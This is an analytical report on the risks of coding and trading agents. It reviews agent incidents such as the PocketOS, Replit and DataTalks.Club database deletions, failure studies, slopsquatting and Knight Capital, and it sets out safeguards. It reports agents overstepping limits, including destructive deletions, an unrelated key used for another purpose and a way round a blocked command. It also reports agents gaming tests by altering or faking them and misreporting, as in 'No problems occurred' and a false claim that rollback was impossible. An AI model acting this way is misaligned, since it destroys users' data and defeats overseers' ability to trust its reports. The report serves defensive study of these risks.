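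In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. Google's threat researchers, who call the group UNC6395, dated the thefts to between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft, which owns Drift, later reported that the attackers had been inside its GitHub account between March and June. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

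Outside attackers stole the records directly and did not need to trick a model, because Salesforce accepted the tokens from anyone who presented them. Even complete resistance to injected instructions would not have prevented the theft. The incident still illustrates a risk of multi-tool agents, because a service that acts in hundreds of companies' accounts has to hold hundreds of credentials, and a thief who gets into the service can take them all at once.

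The attackers also searched the stolen records for more credentials, such as the passwords and tokens that customers often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied data. It replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse.

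## Running code that has not been validated

An agent can do serious damage by running code that nobody checked, even if it stays within its budget, stops on time and reads only what its owner intended. *Validation* means checking that code does what the agent's owner wants, and nothing harmful, before it runs with real consequences. Code here includes whole programs and one-line commands, such as a command that deletes a folder. An agent often runs such a command within seconds of writing it.

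### Degrees of validation

Suppose a trading agent writes a short script to work out how many shares £1,000 will buy. The broker quotes the price in pounds, as 2.50, but the script reads it as pence. It therefore orders 40,000 shares instead of 400, at a cost of £100,000. Four common checks have very different chances of catching the mistake:

| Check | Would it catch the mistake? |
| --- | --- |
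| The code parses, meaning that the computer can read it as a valid program | No, because the arithmetic is valid |
| The code passes tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones | Only if whoever wrote the tests knew the right unit |
| Someone other than the author reads the code | Probably, if the reader knows how this broker quotes prices |
| The code runs on a copy first, in this case a practice account | Yes, if the practice account uses the same unit as the real one and somebody looks at the order |

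If the agent writes its own tests, they will probably assume pence too. A second agent reviewing the code may miss the error for the same reason, especially if it uses the same model and gets the same wrong description of the broker.

The later checks are usually stronger, but they don't make the earlier ones unnecessary. A trial on a copy tests only the code it runs, and someone reading the code might spot a fault in the rest. How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the code could damage, so a command that lists the files in a folder needs hardly any.

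*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a failure that testing the change on a copy of the program would very probably have exposed. A developer asked Claude Code to patch a live program on Cloudflare's hosting platform. The agent added a library for Amazon's storage service without checking that it worked on that platform. The library was genuine and would have worked elsewhere, but it didn't work on Cloudflare's platform, and the program crashed until the developer rolled the change back.

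Code can be unvalidated without being insecure. "Unvalidated" describes only what people did or didn't do before running the code, and much of it works well. Insecure code has a weakness that an attacker could use, and it can pass all four checks if nobody looks for that weakness. Al Hasan and Biswas count insecure practices as a separate category. In one of their cases, an agent presented code as ready for production although it had 16 serious openings for SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into an ordinary input field.

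Correct code can also do harm when an agent runs it in the wrong place. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), a Chinese trade-press article, recounts an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A user asked the agent to delete three virtual machines named 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7, and afterwards acknowledged that work on machine 6 might be lost. The deletion command worked as designed, and only a check of the target would have helped. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Codex* page lists a similar case from July 2026, in which an agent cleaning up after a test emptied a live database because the test settings contained the live address.

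### Commands that run as soon as the agent writes them

A *shell*, the program that carries out typed commands, replaces certain characters and names before running anything. For example, it replaces a tilde (~) with the location of the user's home directory, which holds their personal files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named ~. The agent didn't mark the character as literal, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

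In another of their cases, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a similar loss, which may be the same one. A Reddit user wanted to remove temporary Python folders, but a misplaced backslash made the agent's script erase the drive. This rests on one user's account, but the error is an ordinary one. Each of these commands was valid syntax, so checking that the code parses would have caught none of them.

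Approval by a person may not amount to the third check in the table, because the person often sees only the command and not what it will do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. They also show Codex asking to run a script that replaces one word in one file. One answer offered would approve the script and stop Codex from asking about that editing command again, even though it can rewrite other files.

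Uninformative permission requests were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. Some did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

### The deleted home directory

On 10 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI investor. Shumer had given Codex, running in Ultra mode, a clean-up task. A sub-agent assigned to review work got the value of a variable wrong and ran a command to delete the whole directory without asking for confirmation. Shumer stopped it before it finished.

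The variable was HOME, in which the computer stores the location of the user's home directory. Many programs look there for their settings. An agent that wants to try a program without touching the real settings can proceed like this:

1. Create an empty temporary folder.
2. Set HOME to the location of that folder.
3. Run the program, which now reads and writes its settings in the temporary folder.
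4. Delete the temporary folder.

If HOME has gone back to its original value when the agent deletes "whatever HOME refers to" in the last step, the command deletes the user's real files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI giving much the same explanation for a handful of such reports. He says the model tries to change HOME to define a temporary directory, then deletes HOME by mistake. Sottiaux doesn't explain exactly how the mistake happens. One possibility is that the host starts a new shell for each command, since the changed value of HOME would normally be lost when the first shell closes.

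According to Sottiaux, the deletions most commonly occurred when users gave Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions. In Shumer's case, the sub-agent that ran the command was a reviewer. A reviewer needs to read files but rarely to delete them, so giving it permission to delete them added risk without improving the review.

Chaining agents made another deletion possible. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that developer Joey Kudish's agent finished its task correctly, then began a clean-up Kudish had not requested. The main agent passed a wrong or incomplete file location to a sub-agent, which began deleting files from the home directory. Because a sub-agent starts without the main agent's conversation, it may have been unable to detect the error. Kudish recovered the files from backups.

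The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called these deletions extremely rare, said they should not happen even in unprotected mode, and promised more safeguards. A handful of reports is consistent with a very low deletion rate, but calculating that rate would require the number of full-access runs. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had found that it went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, though still at a low rate. The problem may also affect the newer GPT-6 Sol. In the bug report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger claims a loss of more than $10,000, though nobody appears to have confirmed that account.

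### Invented and poisoned packages

Programmers usually install some of the software they need as *packages*, ready-made pieces of code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Installing a package therefore means running a stranger's code, and an agent with shell access can do it with one short command.

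Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the agent installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, to measure how often models invent names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

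In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, so the gap between leading open and commercial models has closed. But the best 2024 model was already at 3.6%, which suggests that the best models have improved little. Churilov didn't test smaller open models, which may still be much worse.

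These figures don't directly measure the risk for agents, because Churilov tested single answers, whereas an agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for another. The danger comes from invented names that somebody has registered. Of the 2,282 names the models invented, people registered 25 within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. If the same share applies to mentions of invented names, about one package mention in 2,000 would be an invented name that somebody later registers. This estimate is rough because models invent some names far more often than others.

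Churilov's count also leaves out names that attackers had already registered, because it treats a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model suggested it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small local models invent already belong to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. So an agent that checks only whether a package exists will reject nonexistent packages, which are harmless, but may still install malicious ones.

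Al Hasan and Biswas found only one invented package among 547 failures reported by users, although six of the research papers they reviewed covered the problem. This is some evidence that invented names rarely hurt anyone at present, but the evidence is limited because malware that steals passwords usually gives its victims no reason to file a report.

In the best-documented poisoning, which Mandiant investigated at a software company, the package did exist. An attacker had hijacked an AI coding assistant's session on a developer's computer, and the assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. Once the recommendation was accepted, the attacker used the session to install information-stealing software, and collected access tokens for GitHub. The Shai-Hulud worm, a self-copying program, then spread through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories, stealing credentials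 and source code. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which infected another employee's computer when they installed it.

Mandiant recommends checking every package that an AI suggests against a list of approved packages and their checksums. A *checksum* is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. A list of approved names would probably have stopped the first package but not the second, since the company already trusted its own packages. A checksum could have caught the second as long as nobody had approved the altered version. But a matching checksum shows only that the file is the approved one, so somebody still has to examine the file before approving it.

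### Two collections of failures

Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 user reports on the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. They rated 326 of these, or 60%, as high or critical severity. Critical failures did immediate and irreversible harm, such as deleting thousands of lines of working code. Recovery from high-severity failures was possible but took extensive manual work.

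The most common problem was ignoring an instruction or constraint, with 221 failures. Another 134 involved destructive operations, and 100 involved getting around access restrictions. A single failure can appear in several categories. No category covers unvalidated code, so the study doesn't show what share of the failures validation would have prevented. The closest category is probably "false assurance", with 50 failures, in which an agent confidently presents flawed or unchecked work. But many of the destructive operations must also have come from commands that nobody checked.

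Zhong and colleagues looked only at damage to files. Their 290 public reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents. In 158 of them somebody suffered confirmed harm, and in 49 somebody demonstrated a way to cause it. The other 83 describe weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. The percentages below come from the 207 reports in the first two groups, leaving out those where the answer is unknown:

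| Aspect | Result |
| --- | --- |
| What the agent did | Wrote to files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| How the agent reacted | Continued as if nothing was wrong 68%, recognised the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Whether the user could recover | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partly or not at all 40% |

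Agents damaged files slightly more often by writing to them than by deleting them. Some emptied files or replaced working code with placeholders. These errors are particularly bad for chained work, because the file still exists and later steps may use it. An agent's own account is also a poor safeguard. In one report, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

Neither collection shows how often agents fail, because neither includes successful runs. Al Hasan and Biswas found that bug fixing and set-up accounted for over 65% of failures, but if those tasks also make up that share of what people ask agents to do, they are no riskier than the rest. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the chance of failure for a given task. Their sample also includes many cases involving Claude Code, which they attribute to its popularity and busy public issue tracker,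 so the numbers can't be used to rank the tools by safety.

Selection affects the severity figures too. A user who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so both the 60% and the 40% are probably too high for failures in general. The 83% figure for users who noticed immediately is probably too high as well, because people can't report damage they haven't found. Combining the two samples would not help, because both draw on GitHub reports and some failures may appear in each. Most of the failures also involved older models. The collections are much better evidence of how files get damaged than of how often it happens now.

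### Would more testing solve the problem?

More testing would prevent some of these failures, and tests are easy to repeat. But tests normally examine the finished program, and much of the file damage came from commands the agent ran while it was working. Even perfect tests of Shumer's software would not have prevented the deletion of the home directory. Running tests can also have side effects, as the emptied database shows.

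Passing tests may be weak evidence that even the finished program works. Jarmak points out that a reviewer may not know whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour. Adding tests can fix that if someone knows which behaviour to test.

Agents can also make tests pass without doing the task. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports of agents that changed a test's expected result instead of fixing the program. In one of them, the agent also faked test results. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that responded to an error by disabling the code that checked the data. It later wrote, "I was taking shortcuts by commenting out code instead of properly fixing the issues".

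Al Hasan and Biswas identify "reward exploitation", pursuing a measure of success at the expense of the real goal, as a factor in 122 of the 547 failures (22%). This is a broad judgement about causes, and public reports often lack the records needed to confirm it. Only 13 failures fall into their narrower category of hiding an error or failing test instead of fixing it. These cases show that agents do this in ordinary use, but 22% would be far too high as an estimate of how often they game tests.

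A simple calculation shows why gaming limits the value of extra tests. Let d be the share of wrong changes that the tests would catch, and g the share of those that the agent gets through by altering the tests. The share of wrong changes that pass is then

(1 − d) + d·g.

Suppose that 100 changes are wrong and that the agent alters the tests in 10% of the cases where they catch a mistake:

| Tests | Wrong changes that pass, out of 100 |
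| --- | --- |
| Catch 90%, agent can alter them | 19 |
| Catch 95%, agent can alter them | 14.5 |
| Catch everything, agent can alter them | 10 |
| Catch 90%, agent cannot alter them | 10 |

With these invented numbers, preventing the agent from changing the existing tests helps as much as making the tests perfect. It is also much easier, because the host can keep the tests where the agent has no write access and run them from there.

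Locking tests doesn't fully prevent gaming. An agent that can read them could write a program that returns the right answers for the test inputs and fails on everything else. Keeping some tests hidden makes this harder. Al Hasan and Biswas also recommend that tools accept a claim of success only with evidence, such as a record of the commands and the changes to files. That record would reveal a deletion that the tests don't check for, but only after the files were gone.

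## Software deployment: agents that change live systems

Software teams test a change and also move it into production in stages, so that they can catch most mistakes while they are still very easy to undo. An agent with the right credentials can carry out every stage.

| Stage | What happens | Undoing an agent's mistake at this point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit | The agent changes a copy of the code | Discard the copy |
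| Build | Software turns the code into a program that can run | Delete the program and build again |
| Test | The program runs on a test system | Reset the test system, provided it shares nothing with production |
| Approve | A person or an automatic rule accepts the change | Reject the change |
| Release | The new program replaces the old one in production | Put the old program back, but its effects on data and customers remain |
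| Monitor | People or software watch for errors | Slow detection gives the damage time to grow |
| Roll back | The team returns to the previous version | This restores the code but not the data |

A mistake caught by the approval stage wastes only working time. After release, the harm depends on what the new code does before somebody notices. Some teams limit the harm by giving a new version to 1% of customers first, though that helps little if the version damages a database that all customers share.

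### Why code comes back and data often doesn't

A team can roll back code because it keeps every earlier version, and running a program doesn't alter the stored copy. A live database changes whenever a customer does something, and the newest entries may exist nowhere else. If a company backs up its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., the backup lacks 21 hours of entries.

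Damaged data can be harder to repair than deleted data. Suppose an agent's script puts wrong prices into a thousand orders on Monday and nobody notices until Thursday. Restoring the backup from before the script ran would remove the wrong prices but also erase three days of good orders, so the team has to pick out the bad entries by hand.

A change to the data can also block a rollback of the code. If a new version removes the address column from a database, the old version may crash without it. A rollback does not reverse what a program has already done outside the company, such as the loss-making orders that Knight Capital's faulty software sent to the market in 2012.

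As far as the published accounts show, the agent in each of the four cases below caused damage by changing or deleting part of the live system directly, not through a faulty new version that had passed its tests. The stages that protect a release therefore did little to prevent the damage.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account. Railway, the cloud company that stored the database, gave its version through an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

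The table follows the chain step by step, with one change at each step that could have broken it.

| What happened | A single change that could have prevented the loss |
| --- | --- |
| The agent was doing a routine job in *staging*, a test copy of the system, when it met a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at Railway. | The host ends the run when a credential fails and asks a person what to do. |
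| It looked for a key that would let it delete the disk, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. | PocketOS runs the agent in a sandbox that holds only the files for the job. |
| Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the account. | The key works only for web addresses, or only in staging. |
| The agent sent Railway one request to delete the disk, which held the production database. | The host holds back any command that contacts an outside service until a person approves it. |
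| Railway deleted the disk at once. | Railway waits 48 hours before it deletes anything, as it already did for deletions made through its website. |
| The backups disappeared along with the disk. | PocketOS keeps a recent copy with another company, under a different key. |

The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. The last change in the table would have saved most of the data, but it would not have kept the service running.

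Approval would have been a weak safeguard here, because the request showed only the disk's long identifier and gave no sign that it held live data. The narrower key and the 48-hour delay are more dependable because they don't rely on anyone noticing the danger at the time. Ending the run at every failed credential would also work, but it would interrupt many harmless jobs.

Crane says the agent already had written rules, from both Cursor and the company, against running destructive commands unless the user asked. The rule that the agent later quoted was about commands in git, the program that stores versions of code, so it didn't cover deleting a disk at a cloud company. Another rule was never to guess. As a commenter on Hacker News pointed out, such a rule helps only if the model can tell when it is guessing.

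Crane wants cloud companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply by text message. Several commenters objected to simply having the system ask "are you sure?", because an agent determined to finish its task would answer yes. One described a better design, in which the first request deletes nothing and returns a list of what would be deleted, along with a code for a second request that carries out the deletion. An agent could still send the second request, but it might first see the word "production" in the list.

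Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's keys can be limited. Crane wrote that they can't, so every key gives full control. Abdelwahab lists keys for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, which the customer can narrow to a single environment such as staging. He concedes that the key-creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a key with too much access. A staging-only key would have prevented this deletion. But none of these levels limits a key to one kind of operation, such as managing web addresses, so Crane's complaint is partly right.

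### What Railway recovered

The deletion left car rental firms that used PocketOS with no record of the people arriving to collect cars on a Saturday morning. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company kept billing them.

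Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on the Sunday that the data had been recovered, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But by Crane's account, he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion on Friday and received a reply, so the 30 minutes leave out most of the roughly two days the company was without its recent data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, which fits the situation before the recovery.

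Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. But PocketOS could not access the backups without Railway's help, and Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible.

Other Railway customers can't count on the same recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*, reported on Railway's support forum that they had deleted the wrong disk with the same kind of request and lost a production database. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. A later customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, cited the PocketOS recovery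 after a forum reply said that nothing could be done without backups the customer had set up. That customer had deleted tables inside a database, not a whole disk, so the technical options for recovery may have been different.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the deletion of backups. Cooper said the cause was a "rogue customer AI" that used a key with full permissions to call an old part of the system that lacked the delay. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery.

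Railway's account confirms the main technical facts: the key on the user's machine, the request, the immediate deletion and the recovery. Crane is the only source for the agent's task, its rules, the unrelated file and the harm to customers. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor had permission to run commands without asking, which matters a good deal for judging Cursor.

The evidence for why the agent deleted the disk is weaker still. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is plausible, but a model writes such an answer after the event from the text in its context, and the answer may not describe what produced the action. Futurism also warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

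### A freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the system. SaaStr reports that he had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

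The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. The application also used a single database for both development and live data. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on that database. SaaStr says Lemkin's team had never imagined that development and live data would share a database.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if he had believed it and started over. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The company began giving every application separate development and production databases, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current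 documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

The Stack (2025) is sceptical of the story. It notes that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" overstates the status of a quickly built test project, and that Replit's documentation already described a rollback covering database changes. Masad confirmed the deletion, but the eleven warnings and the agent's replies come from Lemkin's account.

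### The swapped file at DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production system of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how several reasonable steps led to the deletion.

Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. It keeps a *state file* that lists everything it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes whatever is on that list. The chain ran as follows:

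1. Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the course platform's existing set-up, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised keeping the two apart, and he overruled it.
2. He was on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found nothing on its list and began to create everything again.
3. He stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.
4. Meanwhile he copied an archive with the old state file onto the new laptop and told Claude about it. Claude unpacked it, which replaced the short list of duplicates with the full list of production resources. Grigorev didn't notice.
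5. Claude proposed to finish the clean-up with "destroy". He thought this sensible and let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a set-up mistake on the new laptop, but without the swap in step 4, the missing file would only have left some duplicates. Claude's context showed that it had unpacked the archive, and Grigorev knew that the archive described production, but nobody connected these facts before the command ran.

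Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found a hidden copy of the database and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. To get help quickly, Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. AWS normally backed up the database at 2 a.m., and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m. If the hidden copy was that day's backup, it would have lacked about 21 hours of work, though Grigorev doesn't mention a gap.

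Grigorev's case shows how an agent can bypass a sound release process. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he tested new code in a development version before moving it to production by hand. But one state file covered both versions, so a single command deleted both. The story is entirely his own testimony, but he teaches Terraform and calls the incident his fault, so he has little reason to make himself look worse than he was.

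### Amazon and Kiro

The fourth case is the most disputed. Four unnamed people told the Financial Times that an AWS system that lets customers examine their cloud costs failed for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). They said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers hadn't obtained approval from a second person, which such changes normally need.

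Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also added mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon had told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

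The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was in use, and it had earlier called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". The rebuttal also omits how long the interruption lasted and what Kiro did, so the 13-hour figure and the account of the decision to delete come only from the unnamed sources.

The newspaper also reported a second outage linked to an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon.

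### Who is to blame?

After the PocketOS deletion, different people blamed the user, the model, the company that made the tool and the cloud provider. One way to test each view is to ask whether a careful person with the same access could have caused the same loss.

Many of the Hacker News commenters blamed Crane, who had let an agent run where it could reach a powerful key and had no recent backup elsewhere. They were also annoyed that he accepted almost no responsibility in his post. Blaming him is fair, because the key and the missing backup would have been dangerous with a human employee too. But companies often trust employees with powerful keys and rely on their judgement. A careful engineer with a staging problem would probably not search unrelated files for somebody else's key and use it to delete a disk. If one did, the company would blame the engineer as well as whoever left the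 key there.

That supports putting some of the blame on the model. The Replit case supports it more strongly, because a careful person who had read eleven warnings against changing anything would have stopped. The DataTalks.Club case supports it less, because Claude gave good advice at the start and Grigorev approved the "destroy" command. He says he wouldn't have unpacked the file and then run "destroy" if he had been working by hand, but two human colleagues could still have done it if one had swapped the file while the other cleaned up.

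It is harder to excuse toolmakers when they have promised protection. Crane cites Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy production environments. A guardrail exists to catch mistakes, so it doesn't matter here whether a careful person would have made this one. Some commenters thought Crane was entitled to rely on that promise, while others thought anyone using an agent should know such promises can't be kept. Without Crane's settings, it is hard to say whether the guardrail failed or was never on. Replit's share of the responsibility is clearer, because it supplied the agent, the shared database and a product with no way to enforce a freeze. It changed the first two within days.

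Madden (2026) generalises this view in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calling such losses failures of tools, not agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which sells database tools, but the forum post by antjanlaban is good evidence for the argument in Railway's case. A customer had apparently made the same kind of deletion without an agent, though the post doesn't rule one out. Railway's fix would have protected both that customer and Crane. One commenter defended Railway by saying that programs can't type "DELETE" into a box, but others pointed out that AWS and Google already let customers lock a database against deletion or keep its backups for some days afterwards.

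Amazon uses the same test in its defence when it says that the problem could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. That is very likely true, but it does not show whether Kiro made the interruption more likely. Answering that would require comparing the rate of such errors per change for engineers with and without agents. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

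Keeping a person between the agent and the system doesn't always prevent failures either, even when that person is free to reject the agent's advice. Amazon said that one of several outages on its shopping site in March 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal page.

### What speed and autonomy add

A person who sent Railway the same request would have lost the disk in the same nine seconds. The agent's speed matters earlier, between meeting an obstacle and acting on it. An engineer who has to find a key, read how a deletion works and type the request has several chances to reconsider or mention it to a colleague. An agent can complete those steps before its owner has looked at the screen.

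Autonomy also means more things can go wrong. Crane had stored the key for one purpose, and the danger arose because the agent was free to use it for another. Grigorev recounts a similar story from social media, in which an agent was blocked from using a deletion command, so it wrote a small program to delete the files. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. This observation comes from a company with a stake in the argument, but it agrees with the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, in which agents mostly continued as if nothing had happened.

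Even if agents' judgement is no worse than a good engineer's, they also increase the risk of loss because they have more chances to make a mistake. Suppose both delete the wrong thing in one of every 10,000 situations where deleting something is tempting. An engineer who meets one such situation a day causes a loss about every 27 years, while a company whose agents meet 100 a day has one about every 100 days. A permanent delete request that seemed tolerable when only engineers used it may therefore be a bad design once agents use it too.

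## Financial trading: agents that place orders and move money

A bad trade can be harder to reverse than a deletion, because a trade has no backup to restore. Once a broker fills an order, somebody else has the money or the shares, and the agent's owner can normally only trade again at the current price.

A trading agent's chain has five links, and each can fail in its own way:

| Link | What the agent does | Example of a failure |
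| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather | Reads news and prices | A fake press release gets into its news feed |
| Form a view | Decides whether to buy, sell or wait | It takes a two-year-old lawsuit for a new one and decides to sell |
| Size the position | Works out how much to trade | It uses last week's portfolio value, although the owner has since withdrawn half the money, so a 2% position becomes 4% |
| Send the order | Places the trade with a broker | The order fills but the reply gets lost, so the agent orders again |
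| Record the result | Updates its list of holdings | It leaves out a sale and tries to sell the same shares the next day |

Most of these errors look like ordinary data at the next step in the chain. If an agent places an order for 4% of a portfolio when it should have been 2%, the order is still valid, and the broker will fill it.

### A lost confirmation

Suppose an agent manages a $100,000 portfolio and decides to put 2% of it into one company's shares. It sends the broker a $2,000 order. The order fills, but a network fault loses the confirmation, so the host reports a timeout and the agent retries, as agents tend to after an error. Five retries also fill, and their confirmations are lost too. The agent now holds 12% of the portfolio in one company, while its own record shows no purchases. If the shares fall by 10%, the owner loses $1,200 instead of $200.

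With r retries, the position can reach 2% × (1 + r). A cap on retries makes the error smaller, but even one retry can double the position. A unique order identifier prevents the error:

1. When the agent decides to buy, the host creates an identifier for that decision and saves it.
2. The host sends the order with the identifier attached.
3. If no reply comes, the host sends the same order again with the same identifier.
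4. The broker finds that it already has an order with that identifier. It places nothing new and reports what happened to the first one.

The host can now retry fifty times and the position stays at 2%, provided the broker supports such identifiers and the host creates only one per decision. If the host creates a new identifier for every message, the broker receives six orders that look unrelated. If the host tells the model that the order failed, the model may order the same purchase again, and the host will treat this as a new decision with a new identifier. It is safer to tell the model that the outcome is unknown and to check the first order with the broker before doing anything else.

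### Knight Capital

In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes through a similar gap between the trades it had made and the program that was sending its orders. It used no language model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, traced the loss to a faulty deployment. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

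1. Knight's router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them out for trading, still contained a feature that the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter had told the feature when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and didn't retest the feature.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace the old feature. The new code reused the same on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
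3. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with the switch on, which started the old feature. Without a working counter, it kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the eventual loss was about $10 million for every minute it ran.

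Knight had warnings and limits, but none could stop an order. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old feature, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit that Knight hadn't connected to the software that sent orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, which showed trades only after they happened. Other traders were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

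### The market access rule

A rule against this kind of accident already existed. The SEC's *risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced what is usually called the market access rule. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
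- orders whose price or size is outside appropriate bounds;
- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them at least once a year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million for its violations, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

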